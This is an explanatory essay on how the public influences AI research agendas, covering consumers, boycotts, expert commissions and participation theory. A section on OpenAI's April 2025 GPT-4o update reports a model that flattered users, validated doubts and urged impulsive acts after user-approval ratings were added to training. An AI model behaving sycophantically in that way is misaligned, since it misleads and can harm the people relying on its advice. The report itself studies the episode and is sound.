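# Public engagement in setting AI research agendas: consumers, experts, parliaments and citizen deliberation

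## How AI research priorities are set and where the public comes in

A research agenda is the set of choices about what researchers study or build, what they leave undone, how much money they spend, how fast they work, and what uses the work is for. In artificial intelligence (AI), a few large companies now make most of these choices. Governments fund a much smaller share of the work, often on the advice of appointed experts, and parliaments influence it less directly through budgets and laws. Most people encounter AI only as users. Public engagement in this field means any arrangement that gives people outside the laboratories and ministries a part in setting the agenda, from an online survey to an assembly with power to decide.

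Influence over the research agenda differs from influence over how a finished product behaves. Product behaviour includes whether a chatbot should discuss suicide, and in what tone. The agenda covers earlier choices, such as whether the chatbot's maker should train a system ten times as large or spend the same money on detecting tumours. A company can consult the public at length about tone without ever asking about the larger system, so a consultation alone is weak evidence that the public influenced the agenda.

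### What a research agenda consists of

The most familiar choice in setting research priorities is which topic to study. Language models learn from human writing, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, cites projections that the supply of good text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Researchers can respond by working on synthetic data, meaning text that AI systems generate, or on getting more out of existing data, but a laboratory that assigns more people to one has fewer for the other.

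Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for computing, in its stock-market filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue, a very large bet that more computing is the right thing to pursue.

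The speed of AI development is also an openly contested choice. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted one for fear that China would gain an advantage.

What AI is used for often depends on who buys it. In 2024, by Stanford HAI's count, US federal agencies spent $810 million on AI through contracts and similar agreements, and the Department of Defense accounted for 74% of it. By contrast, most of the grant money came from the health department (about 42%) and the National Science Foundation (about 38%), which funds basic research.

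The choice not to develop something is the easiest to overlook, because it results in no product. Google's 2018 AI Principles ruled out designing AI for weapons. The company did not need anyone else's consent to drop that pledge in February 2025.

### Who makes the choices now

Industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11. Stanford HAI takes these counts from a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand, using criteria such as technical advance and citations, so they cover only prominent models. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, so outsiders see less of how the work is done.

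Inside a company, very few people can hold the power to set priorities. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure that will apply once the company's shares trade publicly. A special share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the board. Ordinary buyers get one vote per share, and the business partners who hold another class of stock mostly get none. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects, though those people have no vote. Other companies are structured differently, and Anthropic's arrangement goes further than the law requires of an ordinary corporation.

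Even investors with few votes can influence the agenda by ceasing to supply capital. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta will together spend more than $720 billion on capital projects in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, and their investors are watching for returns.

The US government spends far less on AI than private investors do. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) puts federal spending on AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024 combined. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, about fourteen times as much. Neither figure isolates research, because private investment also pays for sales staff and buildings and government contracts also buy finished services, but no plausible correction would close a gap of that size.

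The American ratio does not hold everywhere. China had only $12.4 billion of private AI investment in 2025, but according to Quartz's summary of the same Stanford index, state guidance funds have channelled an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000. The state has far more control over the agenda there, but that does not necessarily give the public a say in it.

Researchers have the most say over priorities when grants fund their work. They usually propose the topic, and other scientists judge the proposal. But by Stanford HAI's figures, the median US federal AI grant was $304,000, which is enough to support a small team but not to train a frontier model. Cheap research can still matter. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than xAI's Grok 4, achieved comparable results on several benchmarks because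 its developers selected its data carefully. Scientists employed by companies have more resources but work within priorities their managers set.

### Consumers and citizens

Members of the public can influence AI as consumers and as citizens. In the consumer role, they buy, use, rate, complain about or abandon products. In the citizen role, they act as members of a political community who give and weigh reasons about what is good for all. A teacher who cancels a chatbot subscription because the chatbot invents quotations is acting as a consumer, but she acts as a citizen when she tells a parliamentary inquiry that public money should go to tools for minority languages, including ones she doesn't speak.

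Consumers' influence also depends on how much they spend, whereas citizens count equally, at least in principle. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use of its models and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so a firm that runs the models all day has far more influence than a household.

People who use AI do not necessarily approve of its research agenda. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), roughly a quarter of US adults used chatbots daily, while majorities thought AI was advancing too quickly. These could in theory be entirely different people, but Pew also found deep scepticism among younger adults. Sales figures cannot capture these views, because customers pay the same price whether they want the industry to move faster or slower.

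People disagree about what a good citizen would do about AI. Hu and Singh (2024), in *Enrolling citizens*, find three ideals in current debates, each inherited from an older tradition of bringing science and the public together. The literate citizen understands the technology, the responsible citizen engages with its direction, and the contributive citizen helps to produce the research. Teaching people how AI works serves the ideal of literacy but can leave the research agenda unchanged.

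### Measuring how much power people get

"Participation" can mean anything from receiving a leaflet to casting a binding vote. Sherry Arnstein (1969), who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in its urban programmes, drew the classic distinctions in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, using a ladder with eight rungs. She defined citizen participation as citizen power, meaning a redistribution that lets excluded people help set goals and allocate resources.

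- Manipulation (1) and therapy (2) are non-participation. Officials put people on rubber-stamp committees to engineer their support, or set about correcting the participants instead of the problem.
- Informing (3), consultation (4) and placation (5) are tokenism. People hear, then speak, then advise from a few seats, while officials keep the right to decide.
- Partnership (6), delegated power (7) and citizen control (8) are degrees of citizen power. Citizens negotiate with officials at the sixth rung, and above it they hold most of the seats or full managerial power.

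In one of Arnstein's cases, survey after survey found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else was possible, and Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was an option. Research agendas are open to the same problem, because whoever writes the list of options has already made much of the decision. Consultation does sometimes work, though. In Denver, planners wanted to teach residents to avoid overpriced local shops. Residents explained that those shops also gave credit and cashed cheques, and the two sides agreed to create credit institutions instead. So a low rung on Arnstein's ladder can still lead to uptake (the extent to which a decision-maker changes a decision because of public input), but does not guarantee it.

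Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. Neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, real programmes might need 150 rungs, and the ladder leaves out the obstacles to climbing it, including racism and paternalism among the powerful and lack of knowledge and organisation among the powerless. The examples came from housing and anti-poverty programmes, though Arnstein expected big business to face the same demands next.

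Practitioners more often use the International Association for Public Participation (IAP2) spectrum, which has five levels, each with a promise to the public.

| Level | Aim | Promise to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Give balanced information about the problem and the options | To keep people informed |
| Consult | Obtain feedback on analysis, options or decisions | To listen, acknowledge concerns and explain how input influenced the decision |
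| Involve | Work with the public throughout, so that its concerns receive consideration | To reflect those concerns in the options and explain how input influenced the decision |
| Collaborate | Share each part of the decision, including the drafting of options | To adopt the public's advice as far as possible |
| Empower | Place the final decision with the public | To carry out what the public decides |

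IAP2 treats every level as legitimate, depending on goals, time and resources, whereas Arnstein regarded consultation on its own as a sham. The spectrum also has no level for manipulation, so organisers who use it to grade their own work cannot score below "inform". Its strength is its promises, which outsiders can check. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, used the spectrum to assess AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States, and concluded that none of the governments had established a real exchange with respondents.

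Public bodies often cannot offer the top level of the spectrum. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Spectrum of engagement* notes that US agencies generally may not give away their decision-making authority. Companies face no such general bar, though their directors still owe duties to the corporation. The spectrum is also under review. Participants in IAP2 Canada's *Designed Spectrum Evolution* asked for stronger promises and a circular or graded design instead of a straight line.

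### The problem of timing

Even extensive public participation can come at the wrong time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that a technology is easy to steer early on, but nobody yet knows its effects well enough to choose a direction. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around it, and change is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which considered dust from untarred roads the most serious problem because dust was the effect its members could see.

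Collingridge's dilemma also affects public engagement. People consulted early must argue about effects that may never occur, while people consulted late find the money already committed. Arnstein had noticed the problem of lateness in city planning, where residents who received information late had little chance to change anything. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are cheap to correct and keeping alternatives open. AI only partly fits the dilemma, because developers train new models every few months and each round reopens some decisions about topic and use. Data centres and long computing contracts are harder to reverse, and the spending figures suggest that this part of the agenda is quickly becoming fixed.

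### What the public says about the pace

American polls in 2026 consistently found that most adults think AI is developing too quickly. In a September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said too quickly, 2% said too slowly and 16% were unsure. A YouGov (2026) poll in early May found that 71% said too fast.

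There is less evidence about the public's own influence, and the closest measure is trust in those who act on people's behalf. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. In a Fox News poll, 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. People with this kind of distrust may want a direct say, but they may equally want better experts or a different government.

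Polls have the weakness that Arnstein saw in the playground surveys. Respondents who answer "too fast" do not say which research should slow down, or what they would give up to slow it. Ortutay and Sanders reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Nobody asked them to weigh one goal against the other. Weighing them takes deliberation, meaning discussion in which people hear evidence, exchange reasons and may change their minds before they recommend or decide.

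### Six views and three disputes

There are six main views of the public's proper role:

- People steer AI well enough as consumers, through what they use and what they abandon.
- Expert commissions, appointed bodies of specialists and stakeholders, should set priorities because they understand the options.
- Parliaments should decide, since voters can remove them, and should hold public consultations open to anyone who wishes to comment.
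- Discourse ethics, the theory of the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, holds that a norm is valid only if all affected could agree to it in free and equal argument.
- Citizens' assemblies, randomly selected groups balanced to resemble the population, should learn, deliberate and make recommendations.
- Critics of invited participation warn of participation-washing, the use of public involvement to make a decision look legitimate without sharing power over it.

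Three disputed questions put these views to the test:

- Can citizens usefully direct publicly funded research?
- Do AI companies act on what the public tells them?
- Can a small assembly speak for millions and keep pace with AI?

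## People as consumers of AI

On the market view, people already steer AI whenever they choose one AI product over another or decide not to use any. Economists call this consumer sovereignty, the idea that producers should make what buyers want, as shown by what they pay for and use. On this view, the public needs no separate channel for influence, because subscriptions, cancellations and daily use already provide one.

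### The case for the market

The best argument for this view is that a committee setting priorities for AI has to guess what a night nurse or a court translator would find useful, and will often guess wrong. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no planner can gather such scattered, local knowledge, whereas prices respond to it without anyone writing it down. Surveys are a poor substitute for prices because answers cost nothing. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot gives up whatever else the money would have bought, which is better evidence that she values it than a survey answer.

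Markets can also serve several tastes at once. Customers who want a chatty assistant and customers who want a terse one can each buy their own, whereas a parliament usually has to settle on one rule for everyone. Consumers also don't have to attend meetings to express their preferences, which matters to people who work shifts or look after children.

A dissatisfied user can also leave at once, without first persuading a majority, and companies that can lose users quickly have good reason to find out what they want. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chatbot users, asked 69 paying ChatGPT customers what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and nearly 15% said they would stop using AI tools. The sample is small and the question hypothetical, but actual market shares have also shifted. According to The Next Web's *Claude earns more revenue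 per user than ChatGPT, Sensor Tower finds*, ChatGPT's share fell from 81% to below 50% in the two years to March 2026, and stood at 46.4% by the end of May as Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude gained ground.

### From ratings to the next model

Sales are a crude signal, since a cancelled subscription gives no reason for the cancellation. Chatbot companies can also collect reactions to individual answers and use them in training. The process that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) runs roughly like this:

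1. The company takes a base model, already trained on a large body of data, and fine-tunes it on examples of good answers.
2. It chooses a set of reward signals, which rate new answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. Such a signal often comes from a reward model, a second model that learns from people's ratings to predict how much they will like an answer.
3. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning.
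4. The company gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns with those for the old one. If it releases the new version, users' reactions to that version can go into the next round.

To turn people's choices into scores, researchers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose raters see two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. If the answers have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability P that a rater prefers A is

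P = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

Dividing P by the probability that the rater prefers B gives the odds, and the natural logarithm of the odds is the gap between the scores:

s(A) − s(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The company adjusts the reward model until its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible across many such pairs. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has rated. This calculation illustrates the usual method, but OpenAI may use a different method for its thumbs data, since users rate one answer at a time and the company's account gives no formula.

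The formula leaves out people who never rate. If 1,000 people saw the two answers, 100 of them rated, and 70 of those chose A, the gap would be 0.85 even if the other 900 all preferred B. The 30 raters who chose B only make the gap smaller, so training still pushes the model towards A for everyone. OpenAI conceded a version of this problem in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, writing that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, a single default "can't capture every preference".

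Ratings are more democratic than sales in one way, because a free user's rating can count as much as a subscriber's. But the company decides which signals to use and how much weight to give each.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Giving users' ratings more weight in training can contribute to sycophancy. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI traced the change to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together these adjustments had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

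Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it liked it, and the company released it on that basis. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday, April 28, began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

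The speed of the correction is a fair argument for the market view. No parliament or commission would have acted within four days, and user feedback helped alert the company. But users' approval had also helped to produce the fault and get it past review. A thumbs-up records only whether someone liked an answer at that moment, not whether she would want an adviser who always agrees with her or whether the advice turned out well. OpenAI's remedy was to rely less on this kind of approval. It promised to block releases over bad behaviour even when tests with users looked good, and to give more weight to its testers' judgment.

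### The protest that brought GPT-4o back

Four months later, users won a much clearer victory. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made its new model, GPT-5, the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many found GPT-5 cold. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored GPT-4o as an option. He told reporters that the company had "totally screwed up" parts of the launch (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*).

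The protesters wanted different things. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some posters also demanded rights, such as the right to choose their own model. Roughly half of the 31 posts with the strongest language of coercion, such as "forced", included such demands, compared with 15% of the posts with little or no talk of lost choice. Thirty-one posts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that some customers had begun to argue about the company's decision-making as well as its product.

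The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, when 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. Other people protested on Reddit, and some announced they had cancelled their subscriptions, so 381 is not the total number of protesters. Even so, a vocal minority got its way quickly, and nobody asked the other users what they thought.

The victory was temporary. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, Altman restored the model for Plus subscribers and said usage would guide how long it stayed. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

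OpenAI had set the conditions behind that figure, so it is weaker evidence of what consumers wanted than it seems. Users on the free plan counted in the total but could not choose GPT-4o. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI also confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. Even 0.1% of such a large user base could be several hundred thousand people. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. In October 2026 supporters were still campaigning, and one had drawn up a plan for OpenAI to publish the trained model so that others could run it, according to 凤凰网's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report.

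OpenAI acted on the complaints in later models. It said that feedback from subscribers had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. In its *Model release notes*, OpenAI also credits user feedback for the tone and conversational flow of GPT-5.3 Instant.

### The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign against an AI company so far had political aims. According to Futurism, QuitGPT, a movement that urges people to delete ChatGPT, first objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political committee supporting President Trump, and to the US immigration agency's use of a recruitment tool built on ChatGPT. Its bigger grievance came at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Anthropic had refused to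 let the department use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could include surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced his company's agreement hours after the government cut ties with Anthropic.

Americans uninstalled ChatGPT's mobile app 295% more often on Saturday, February 28 than on the day before, according to estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose by 775%. Daily US users fell by 13% that Saturday but were down only 2% on the previous week, which is a better comparison if people use chatbots less at weekends. On Monday, daily users worldwide rose by 3%.

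Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* that Claude ranked 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements and stayed in the top ten after them, so the boycott of ChatGPT explains at most its rise within the top ten.

OpenAI changed the contract within days, though the agreement remained in force. In an internal memo reported by Fortune (2026), Altman wrote that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the agreement. On March 2 the company added a clause against using its systems for domestic surveillance of US persons, according to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI said the clause clarified principles the department already shared, and did not credit the boycott. The timing suggests that public anger mattered, though journalists and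 a rival company were pressing the same point that weekend.

The boycott's longer-term effect on ChatGPT is hard to separate from ordinary competition. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) found in June that the app's daily users in the United States had fallen by 12% since January, while Claude's had grown twelvefold from a much smaller base. It also found that Claude was not taking mobile users from ChatGPT, because most people who used Claude in January also used ChatGPT, and that overlap was growing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* argued that ChatGPT had been losing ground before the boycott because of advertisements, stronger rivals and the ease of trying alternatives. CTV News reported that OpenAI went from 900 million weekly users worldwide in late February to more than a billion active users later in the year.

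According to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026), QuitGPT claimed by June that four million people had taken action. That total is much larger than the figures above suggest, but it included people who had only signed a pledge or shared a post.

### Consumers, citizens and people outside the market

The boycotters used their power as consumers to make an argument as citizens. The American philosopher Mark Sagoff explained in *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) why the two roles can conflict. He had asked students about Mineral King, a wild valley in California where Disney planned a ski resort. Many said they would happily visit the resort, and few would ever hike into the wilderness, yet nearly all of them opposed building it. Sagoff saw no contradiction. He thought the students expressed a consumer preference when they considered their own weekends, and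 a judgment that others could dispute with reasons when they considered what their country should do with the valley.

Economists reply that the students gave up nothing by opposing the resort, so their answers may not reflect their real preferences. The same doubt applies to polls on the pace of AI, though sales figures are no better a guide to what people think about it. Economists also say they can put a price on such judgments by asking how much people would pay to keep a valley wild. Sagoff answered that how much someone would pay has no bearing on whether her reasons are good. Members of a British public panel came to a similar view after a year of discussing AI. They wrote in Connected by Data's *Beyond Tech Experts* that good engagement is more than market research, because it means thinking through the consequences of design decisions with the people affected. Companies occasionally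 run such discussions, but users cannot take part in one by clicking a thumbs-up button.

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster argued in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) that consumer sovereignty is acceptable to the extent that a buyer chooses between options that differ only in how they affect the buyer. Political choices also affect other people, so those who make them should have to defend them in public. Much of AI is political in this sense. For example, a person under surveillance may never have used ChatGPT and may have no subscription to cancel. The clause that OpenAI added in March 2026 does not protect her either if she is neither a US national nor in the United States.

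Economists would tax such harms or make companies liable for them, so that prices reflect the damage. That can work well, but a legislature or a court first has to settle what counts as harm and how much it costs. Elster saw limits to public discussion, too. It takes time, it can produce conformity instead of real agreement, and people learn to present their own interests as everybody's.

### Preferences that products help to form

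Consumer sovereignty also assumes that people's wants exist before the products that meet them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster examined the reverse case, in which people adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The users who grieved for GPT-4o came to like its warmth by talking to it, and OpenAI had trained it to be warm. If a company's product created the preference it satisfies, its sales are weak evidence that the company chose the right product to build.

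All tastes come from somewhere, though, and a love of opera is no less valid because it began with a free ticket. Long use can also make a preference better informed. Customers' tastes have not so far pushed AI towards ever more flattery, as some feared. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experimental study, concluded that existing models are not sycophantic enough to make people's choices diverge and are not on course to become so, though it noted that consumer demand could still push companies in that direction.

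A harder problem is that chatbot customers, like the mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys, can choose only among options that others have set. New firms can widen the choice if they see demand, and cheap open models make it easier for them to enter the market. But no firm can offer customers a slower pace of development across the whole industry, because its competitors would carry on.

### Exit and voice

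In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways customers can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick and customers don't have to explain themselves, so managers have to guess why they left. Voice takes more effort, but managers learn what the customers' reasons are. Loyalty makes people more willing to stay and complain.

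Leaving and complaining can weaken each other. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad although lorries competed with it for freight. The customers who cared most about service, and would have complained loudest, had switched to lorries, and the railway could survive without their money. The same could happen to an AI company if its most critical users leave first. OpenAI's critics who moved to Claude in March 2026 could no longer threaten to cancel their subscriptions.

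In the GPT-4o protest, by contrast, users complained because they could hardly switch to another company's chatbot. Lai found that many of them thought of their companion as inseparable from OpenAI's model, so a rival chatbot was no substitute. Wu similarly argues that habits built around one model may not transfer to another. The users' complaints worked only as long as OpenAI was willing to run the old model.

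Hirschman also warned that competition can leave firms exchanging dissatisfied customers. Each firm loses some people and gains others, so none has to change the practices they share. In the AI market, someone who leaves ChatGPT for Claude or Gemini gets answers in a different tone and pays a different company, but that company is also investing heavily in larger models. The only way to avoid supporting such companies as a customer is to use none of their products. Marcus (2026) urged this in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, arguing that the leading companies were doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent. But someone who boycotts every product still lives in a society that AI is changing.

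### What consumers have changed

Consumers have changed how AI products behave. They got OpenAI to bring back a model for six months and make its successors warmer, and they probably helped to add a clause to a military contract. The clause comes closest to the research agenda, since it limits one use of the technology. OpenAI did not say in any of these cases that it had cancelled or slowed a line of research, or moved money to another, because of what users wanted.

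At a dinner with reporters in August 2025, Altman apologised for the GPT-5 launch and told them to expect OpenAI to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, Roytburg reported. He also said the company already had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them. Customers could influence the personality of the model on sale, but by then OpenAI had already built its successors and was planning the infrastructure for later ones. Anthropic's spending commitments show the same order of events.

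A defender of the market would answer that investors are betting this money on what consumers will want, and will lose it if they guess wrong. Revenue does influence what companies work on. In December 2026 OpenAI reportedly told its staff to concentrate on short-term revenue instead of adding users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026). That should give paying customers, including businesses, more influence over the company's priorities and free users less. Although a company can withdraw a product that customers reject in 2030, and its investors will bear the loss, by then it will have done the research and built the data centres.

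## Experts and expert commissions

Researchers know about work on AI years before customers can react to it, and they can judge which problems are close to a solution. Some people conclude that scientists should choose their own problems. Others want governments to appoint specialists to advise on what to fund. Both groups trust experts, but the best-known defender of scientists' freedom thought planning by committee was mostly futile.

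### Letting scientists choose

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting scientists choose their own problems in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each of them takes a share of the pieces and works alone, few pieces will fit together. If one person directs the rest, the group can do no better than its director. They do best when they work in sight of one another, because whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see which next steps it makes possible. Polanyi thought science advances in the same way, with each scientist reading what the others have published and picking the problem she is best placed to solve next. Nobody needs to know what the finished picture will look like.

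Scientists also have to judge each other's work. Each understands only a small part of science but can assess the fields next to her own. Polanyi argued that because these areas of expertise overlap, a common standard of merit extends from astronomy to medicine, and that funders should use it to award grants.

Polanyi thought outsiders cannot direct research because nobody can foresee what it will be good for. "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," he wrote. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell appeared on a BBC programme, and neither could think of a technical use for Einstein's theory of relativity, though the first atomic bomb exploded within months.

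The bomb is an awkward example, since a government built it by directing thousands of people towards a single purpose. Polanyi explicitly excluded industrial and government laboratories from his argument. As the philosopher Márta Fehér explains, he separated pure science, which seeks truth for its own sake, from applied science, which aims to be useful. Most frontier AI research is applied, and companies keep much of it secret. Researchers cannot adjust to results they cannot see, so the jigsaw argument supports open university research far better than a company's secret plans. Hartl (2012), in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science*, would moderate Polanyi's conclusions but takes seriously his warnings about economic influence on science.

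The history of AI only partly supports Polanyi. By the early 2000s most computer scientists had lost interest in neural networks, the technique behind today's chatbots. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) began funding a small group of enthusiasts under Geoffrey Hinton in 2004. A public vote would have been unlikely to choose them, but mainstream scientific opinion had passed them over too. Polanyi accepted that scientific opinion sometimes discourages original work, but thought the risk worth taking to keep out cranks.

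Polanyi conceded that people might come to abhor science and stop whole branches of it. If discoveries are unpredictable, as he argued, citizens will struggle to pick the research that will produce useful results, but they can still decide to slow a field down or leave some research undone.

### Why governments appoint commissions

Government officials who fund research can rarely tell whether a proposed project is feasible, but a commission can bring in people who can. If its members come from different fields and employers, they can also catch each other's mistakes before anyone has spent much. In AI, the people with the most recent knowledge of frontier systems mostly work for companies, so a commission without industry members would lack some of that knowledge. Some commissions also include elected politicians, as the German Bundestag's commission of inquiry on AI did.

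Polanyi had seen such planning fail. In 1945 the committee that distributed public money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the country's academy of sciences, to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. A year later the society sent the universities seven recommendations for new schools of research. One, for analytical chemistry, should have concerned Polanyi as a professor at Manchester, but nobody there told him about it. He concluded that if the Royal Society could not improve on scientists' own choices, no central authority could. One committee's failure is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, especially since universities were free to ignore its advice.

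### Kitcher's well-ordered science

The philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts that experts know best what a line of research might achieve. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argued that this gives them no special authority on which achievements matter most. He called science well ordered if its priorities match those that informed citizens would choose after deliberating together. The imagined discussion goes roughly like this:

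1. People from different walks of life start with the wishes they already have. Experts explain what various lines of research could lead to, and the participants learn about each other's needs. Kitcher called the wishes that result "tutored" preferences.
2. The participants agree on the outcomes they want most, or vote if they cannot agree.
3. Experts estimate how likely each line of research is to produce those outcomes, and at what cost.
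4. The participants divide the money, within moral limits on how scientists may carry out the research.

Experts can estimate a research programme's chance of success, but they cannot work out from that how much a success is worth. Suppose two programmes cost the same. Experts give the first, on better coding assistants, a 30% chance of success, and the second, on software that understands people with slurred speech, a 10% chance. If the participants value success in the second four times as highly, its expected value is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, against 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the first, so the second should get the money. If they value it only twice as highly, its expected value falls to 0.2 and the first should get the money.

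Polanyi would have objected to the third step. In 1905 no expert could have assigned meaningful probabilities to the possible uses of relativity. The objection is strong for basic research and weaker for most commercial AI, where companies and their investors already invest based on such forecasts.

Kitcher rejected both rule by scientists alone and "vulgar democracy", in which uninformed preferences decide. He did not require the discussion to take place, since a wise minister might arrive at the same priorities without it. This makes the ideal hard to apply, because any commission can assert that informed citizens would agree with it, and nobody can check without informing some citizens and asking them. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), Kitcher moved closer to proposing this, suggesting that small groups of citizens should learn about research from the inside and help to connect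 scientists with everyone else.

### The EU's expert group

The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group is best known for its ethics guidelines, but its task also included "guidance for a strategic research agenda on AI", as AlgorithmWatch noted in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019).

Industry was the largest bloc. In answer to a parliamentary question, Breton (2022), then the responsible commissioner, gave the final membership as 23 people from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Earlier counts differ, partly because members came and went. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 26 industry representatives, including those from lobby associations, and only four ethics experts among 52 members. Breton defended the mix by saying that the work covered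 research, business and law as well as ethics, and that the Commission needed companies of different sizes from different sectors.

The choice of members was contested. According to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), internal documents showed that the Commission had planned for more members from civil society and fewer from companies. The European Trade Union Confederation got a seat only because a smaller union gave up its own. At least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with financial ties to large technology companies. Two of them, the academics Luciano Floridi and Andrea Renda, replied that the money had not affected their independence. Breton said that the Commission had scrutinised the declarations of interest from members who sat in a personal capacity. The Commission refused to release these declarations, so outsiders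 cannot repeat the check.

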